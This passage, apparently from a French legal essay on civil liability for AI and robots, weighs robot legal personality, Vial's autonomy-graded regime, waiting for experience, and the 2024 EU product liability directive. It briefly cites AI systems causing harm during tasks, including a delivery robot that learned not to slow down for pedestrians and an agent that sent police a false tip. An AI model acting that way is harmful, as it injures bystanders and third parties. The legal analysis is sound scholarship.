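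Rozenfeld (2021) interviewed him at length in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*. He distinguished machines, which always do the same thing under the same conditions, from robots, which decide and move for themselves. Two self-driving cars from one manufacturer, he argued, will behave differently if one learned in London and the other in Mexico City, so making the manufacturer pay for both is arbitrary and acceptable only as a stopgap. He would make the robot liable without fault, as a company is liable for its own debts, and have the robot's insurer pay the victim. He expected robots to have some equivalent of legal personality within ten years.

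Bensoussan denies that this would free manufacturers from liability or make robots equal to people. He cites the MEP Mady Delvaux, who wanted to simplify complicated law so that victims are compensated. Some of the researchers who protested to the European Commission in 2018 argued that a status modelled on that of natural persons would give robots human rights, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

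He is right about the two cars, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because liability without fault settles who should bear a risk regardless of who or what shaped the behaviour. No two dogs behave alike either, and French law still makes the owner pay for a bite.

Insurance would provide most of the compensation in his scheme, and it doesn't require the robot to be a legal person. French motorists have had to insure their cars since 1958. Suppose the law gave the grocer's delivery robot legal personality and €10,000 of its own. A pedestrian with a €100,000 claim would collect a tenth of it, unless somebody had bought insurance for the robot. If somebody had, the insurer could just as easily pay on the grocer's behalf.

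Bensoussan weakens his case by comparing the manufacturer to parents who are liable for their children. A child is already a legal person, and a French court can hold even a toddler liable, but victims sue the parents because the parents have the money.

### "Useless" and "dangerous"

Courtois and colleagues dismissed legal personality in a paragraph, as both useless and dangerous. They asked which robots would qualify, and by what test. To keep robots safe, they trusted standards imposed on designers, manufacturers and users more than duties programmed into a robot and owed by it personally. They also pointed out that somebody would have to put money into a robot's estate before it could pay compensation. They saw a danger to legal categories because a robot person would be a "chimera", half person and half thing, with both rights of its own and an owner.

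Loiseau returned to the subject alone in 2018, in a *Semaine Juridique* article in whose title he called robot personality a "legal monstrosity". According to Rouvière's summary and commentary, *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité* (2018), Loiseau held that the contradiction between person and thing remains even if the personality is purely technical, and that product liability and liability for things would already cover the damage. Loiseau therefore suspected an ideological motive of bringing robots into a kind of humanity. He saw precedents in the fundamental rights of companies and the promotion of animals as "sentient beings", and feared a hierarchy of persons ranked by their technology.

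The contradiction alone doesn't settle the matter, since a company is a legal person and people still buy and sell companies, although strictly they trade the shares. The charge of ideology has some basis, at least against Bensoussan, who speaks of an "artificial species" and a right to dignity. He also wants to apply human rights to robots, though he seems to mean partly that designers should build robots to respect those rights, much as they must program a self-driving car to follow the highway code.

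Rouvière, a legal theorist at Aix-Marseille, added that the fiction of legal personality could mislead people if it were applied to robots. Courts and legislators have already applied it to gods and to nature. A Hindu idol has gone to court in India to recover property, the Court of Appeal in London accepted an appeal in the name of the god Shiva over a statuette, and Bolivia made nature a legal person in 2010. Nobody is misled in these cases, because a human being speaks on the holder's behalf. A robot imitates human actions, so people might take its personality for a fact. If the law declared robots to be persons, lawyers could claim new rights for them, such as a right to careful maintenance or a reasonable working life.

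He conceded that this would sound like science fiction until a robot could draft a lawsuit and summon its owner to court. Chatbots now draft lawsuits but lack the legal standing to bring them, so Rouvière's warning about granting that standing has more force than it had in 2018.

The European Parliament quickly changed its mind and said, in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, that AI systems did not need legal personality.

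### Vial's regime, graded by autonomy

In his 2022 thesis, Vial also calls for new law, but he would keep people and companies liable. He accepts that an AI system can be a "product" but argues that the legal concept of a defect does not fit it. He favours liability without fault because in many accidents nobody could establish what the user or designer did wrong, and because victims are better off if the law specifies in advance who must pay.

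He sorts AI systems by how much control people have over them while they learn and while they act. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, would keep a register of all of them. Designers of the least autonomous systems would only have to file a declaration. All other systems would need the CNIL's approval before use, with independent experts advising on the fully autonomous ones.

The class then decides who compensates a bystander. The table applies his rules to a €100,000 injury where nobody has shown a design defect.

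| Class of system | Control while it acts | User bears | Designer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | User can stop it or change its course, and also controls much of its learning | €100,000 | Nothing |
| Second degree | User can stop it or change its course | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Third degree | User can only stop it | €25,000 | €75,000 |
| Fully autonomous | None | Nothing | €100,000 |

Vial offers the third-degree split as an example. A judge would set the exact shares, but the designer would always bear more than half. In the second and third degrees, the victim can collect the whole sum from either party. If she proves a design defect, the designer bears everything, whatever the class. If the designer can't be found, the supplier takes its place, and if the supplier can't be found either, the user does. Vial says he wants to discourage companies from building fully autonomous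 systems.

His regime would help the pedestrian hit by the robot that had taught itself not to slow down. The grocer can stop the robot but can't steer it, so the robot belongs to the third degree. The parties could still argue about whether the habit was a design defect, because Vial's test is whether the robot acted abnormally given its purpose, its learning and its surroundings. But the pedestrian could be compensated before that was settled, since the answer would affect only what the grocer and the designer owed each other.

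Users who are themselves hurt, like the man with the symptom-checking app, gain more, because under Vial's rules the designer compensates them even without a defect.

Designers would have some incentive to game the classes. A designer that added a joystick to the delivery robot could argue for the second degree and cut its share from €75,000 to €50,000, even if no grocer ever used it. Approval would also be slow, because the CNIL would have to examine each use of a general-purpose model. The same model may run both a translation tool that a person checks line by line and an agent that nobody watches. Vial's procedure for moving a system from one class to another would add to the CNIL's work.

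### The argument for waiting

In 2017, Courtois and colleagues thought it was too early to adopt either alternative, or to choose one liability regime over another, because nobody yet knew which accidents would be common or what insurers would cover. They thought the legislator could correct details such as the development-risk defence if experience confirmed the suspected weaknesses of existing law.

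They also recommended gaining experience deliberately through experimental laws, which Article 37-1 of the French Constitution allows for a limited purpose and duration. Parliament could, for instance, have required hospitals to keep their surgical robots' logs for three years, then checked whether injured patients had found it easier to prove their claims.

The group cited point 51 of the Parliament's resolution to support the view that new instruments would not be possible for another ten to fifteen years, until sometime between 2027 and 2032. This reading is doubtful, because point 51 asked the Commission for a legislative proposal on the legal questions foreseeable over the next ten to fifteen years. The Parliament therefore wanted a law before those questions became pressing. Even on the group's reading, the wait could end as early as next year.

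Waiting did avoid one mistake. The Parliament's 2017 description of a "smart robot" required at least some physical support, so a law built on it would not have covered ChatGPT or the software agents that followed.

Waiting also put a burden on victims. By experience the group meant disputes, and each one needs an injured person with the money and patience to sue. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes courts working out, one decision at a time, how designers and users should share liability. The group had hoped for roughly this process, but harm that goes undetected or is settled privately adds nothing to it. Insurers may not give legislators much guidance on sharing the risk either, since some large American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

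### Where the three positions part

The disagreement over a gap in the law is partly about what "gap" means, since a judge can have a rule to apply even if, as Vial holds, the rules fit AI badly. The group is more convincing about a bystander hit by a moving robot, because her claim against the keeper is already strong. Vial is more convincing about injured users and about machines whose owner may not control them enough to be their keeper.

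They disagree more deeply about proof. The group would leave the victim to prove a defect, while the producer holds the test results and logs. Vial and Bensoussan would both relieve her of that burden, but their proposals would make someone pay for accidents that no reasonable care would have prevented. A small developer may find that liability hard to insure.

Delaying legislation looks harmless only if existing law already compensates most victims, so anyone who sees a serious gap will want to act sooner. Self-driving cars were the only case where all sides favoured early rules.

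### Self-driving cars

Courtois and colleagues made this exception because they thought the public would not accept the cars without rules on safe use and compensation. France had allowed tests on public roads by an ordinance of August 2016, and another ordinance followed in April 2021.

Bensoussan read the 2021 ordinance as a tacit recognition of robot personality. He argued that if a driver delegates the driving, the delegate must be autonomous and ought to be responsible. But the ordinance deals with criminal liability. While the automated system is in control, the driver is not liable for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres, provided he takes over when the system signals him to. Instead, the manufacturer can be prosecuted for deaths and injuries if it was at fault.

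Compensation still comes from the 1985 statute on road accidents. A pedestrian claims from the car's insurer and doesn't need to know whether a person or a program was steering. She loses her claim for injuries only in extreme cases, such as when her own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. The old law was good enough for her, which supports the group's general view more than its exception.

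The owner in the driver's seat is worse off. If the software steers his car into a tree and no other vehicle is involved, he has no one to claim from under the statute. Unless he has bought extra cover, he must sue the manufacturer and prove a defect.

### What the 2024 directive changes

The EU adopted its new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, in October 2024 rather than waiting until 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Kowalski (2026) explained the directive to the council of the Paris Bar in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*.

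The directive covers software, updates and the digital services that a product needs to work. Someone harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product may be able to sue the importer, the manufacturer's representative in the EU or the warehouse company that shipped the goods. Compensation also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, such as family photographs on a faulty phone. The directive removes the €500 threshold that France applied to property damage.

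The new rules on evidence matter most for AI. A victim who has made her claim plausible can ask the judge to order the defendant to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

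Suppose the grocer buys his delivery robot in 2027. Because the manufacturer still sends it updates, the robot remains within the manufacturer's control under the directive. The manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that the software acquired its dangerous behaviour after the sale. It keeps the development-risk defence, but must now prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the robot was within its control. If data from its other robots showed pedestrians jumping aside month after month, that defence would fail. The legislator has thus adapted the detail that Courtois and colleagues picked out.

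The directive would also probably prevent France from adopting Vial's scheme, which would make designers pay for injuries even without a defect. Kowalski stresses that member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the directive's, apart from listed exceptions. Vial would therefore have to persuade the EU.

The most measurable disadvantage of having waited is that older products remain subject to the old rules. If a robot sold in November 2026 injures someone in 2035, she will have to prove its defect without the new presumptions.

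### France and the 9 December deadline

Member states must write EU directives into national law. In December 2025, the member of parliament Houlié asked the justice minister in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853* when the government would transpose that directive, and whether it would at the same time carry out the general reform of civil liability that France began in 2017 and never finished.

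The ministry sent the Paris Bar a draft in January 2026. Kowalski found it broadly faithful to the directive but noted that it omitted medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, and did not expressly cover companies that make software components for other people's products. The last omission relates to the imbalance between robot maker and AI developer that Courtois and colleagues had described nine years earlier. Under the directive, the victim can sue either company or both, and Kowalski wanted this written plainly into French law.

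France will probably miss the deadline. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, the official file, dates the government's latest bill to bring French law into line with EU law to 25 November 2026. The bill covers consumer law, among other subjects, but Parliament could hardly pass any bill of this kind in two weeks. ActuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported on 3 December that Parliament had not yet adopted the previous one.

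A late transposition hurts victims because a private person can't rely directly on a directive against a company. French judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. They could therefore treat software as a product, and they can already order disclosure, but they would find it harder to apply presumptions that appear nowhere in the Civil Code. France also transposed the 1985 directive ten years late, and in the meantime the Cour de cassation stretched the Code's older articles to reach similar results.

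### The losses that remain outside

Even if the directive were transposed on time, some victims would still have to rely on the old rules. Houlié's question lists purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination among the harms that the directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a current example. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable even without fault if a defect in the agent injures someone or destroys private data, and no contract clause can exclude this liability. But the directive does not cover a customer's loss of money caused by the agent. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear such losses if they gave an agent their login details.

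The Commission had proposed a second directive in September 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output, though the victim would still have had to prove the fault. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) record in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and completed the withdrawal on 6 October 2025. EU law therefore has no general civil liability regime for AI.

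The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses product liability doesn't cover, such as the shopkeeper who lost business after an AI agent sent the police a false tip. His best claim is still for fault, under an article whose wording has hardly changed since 1804.
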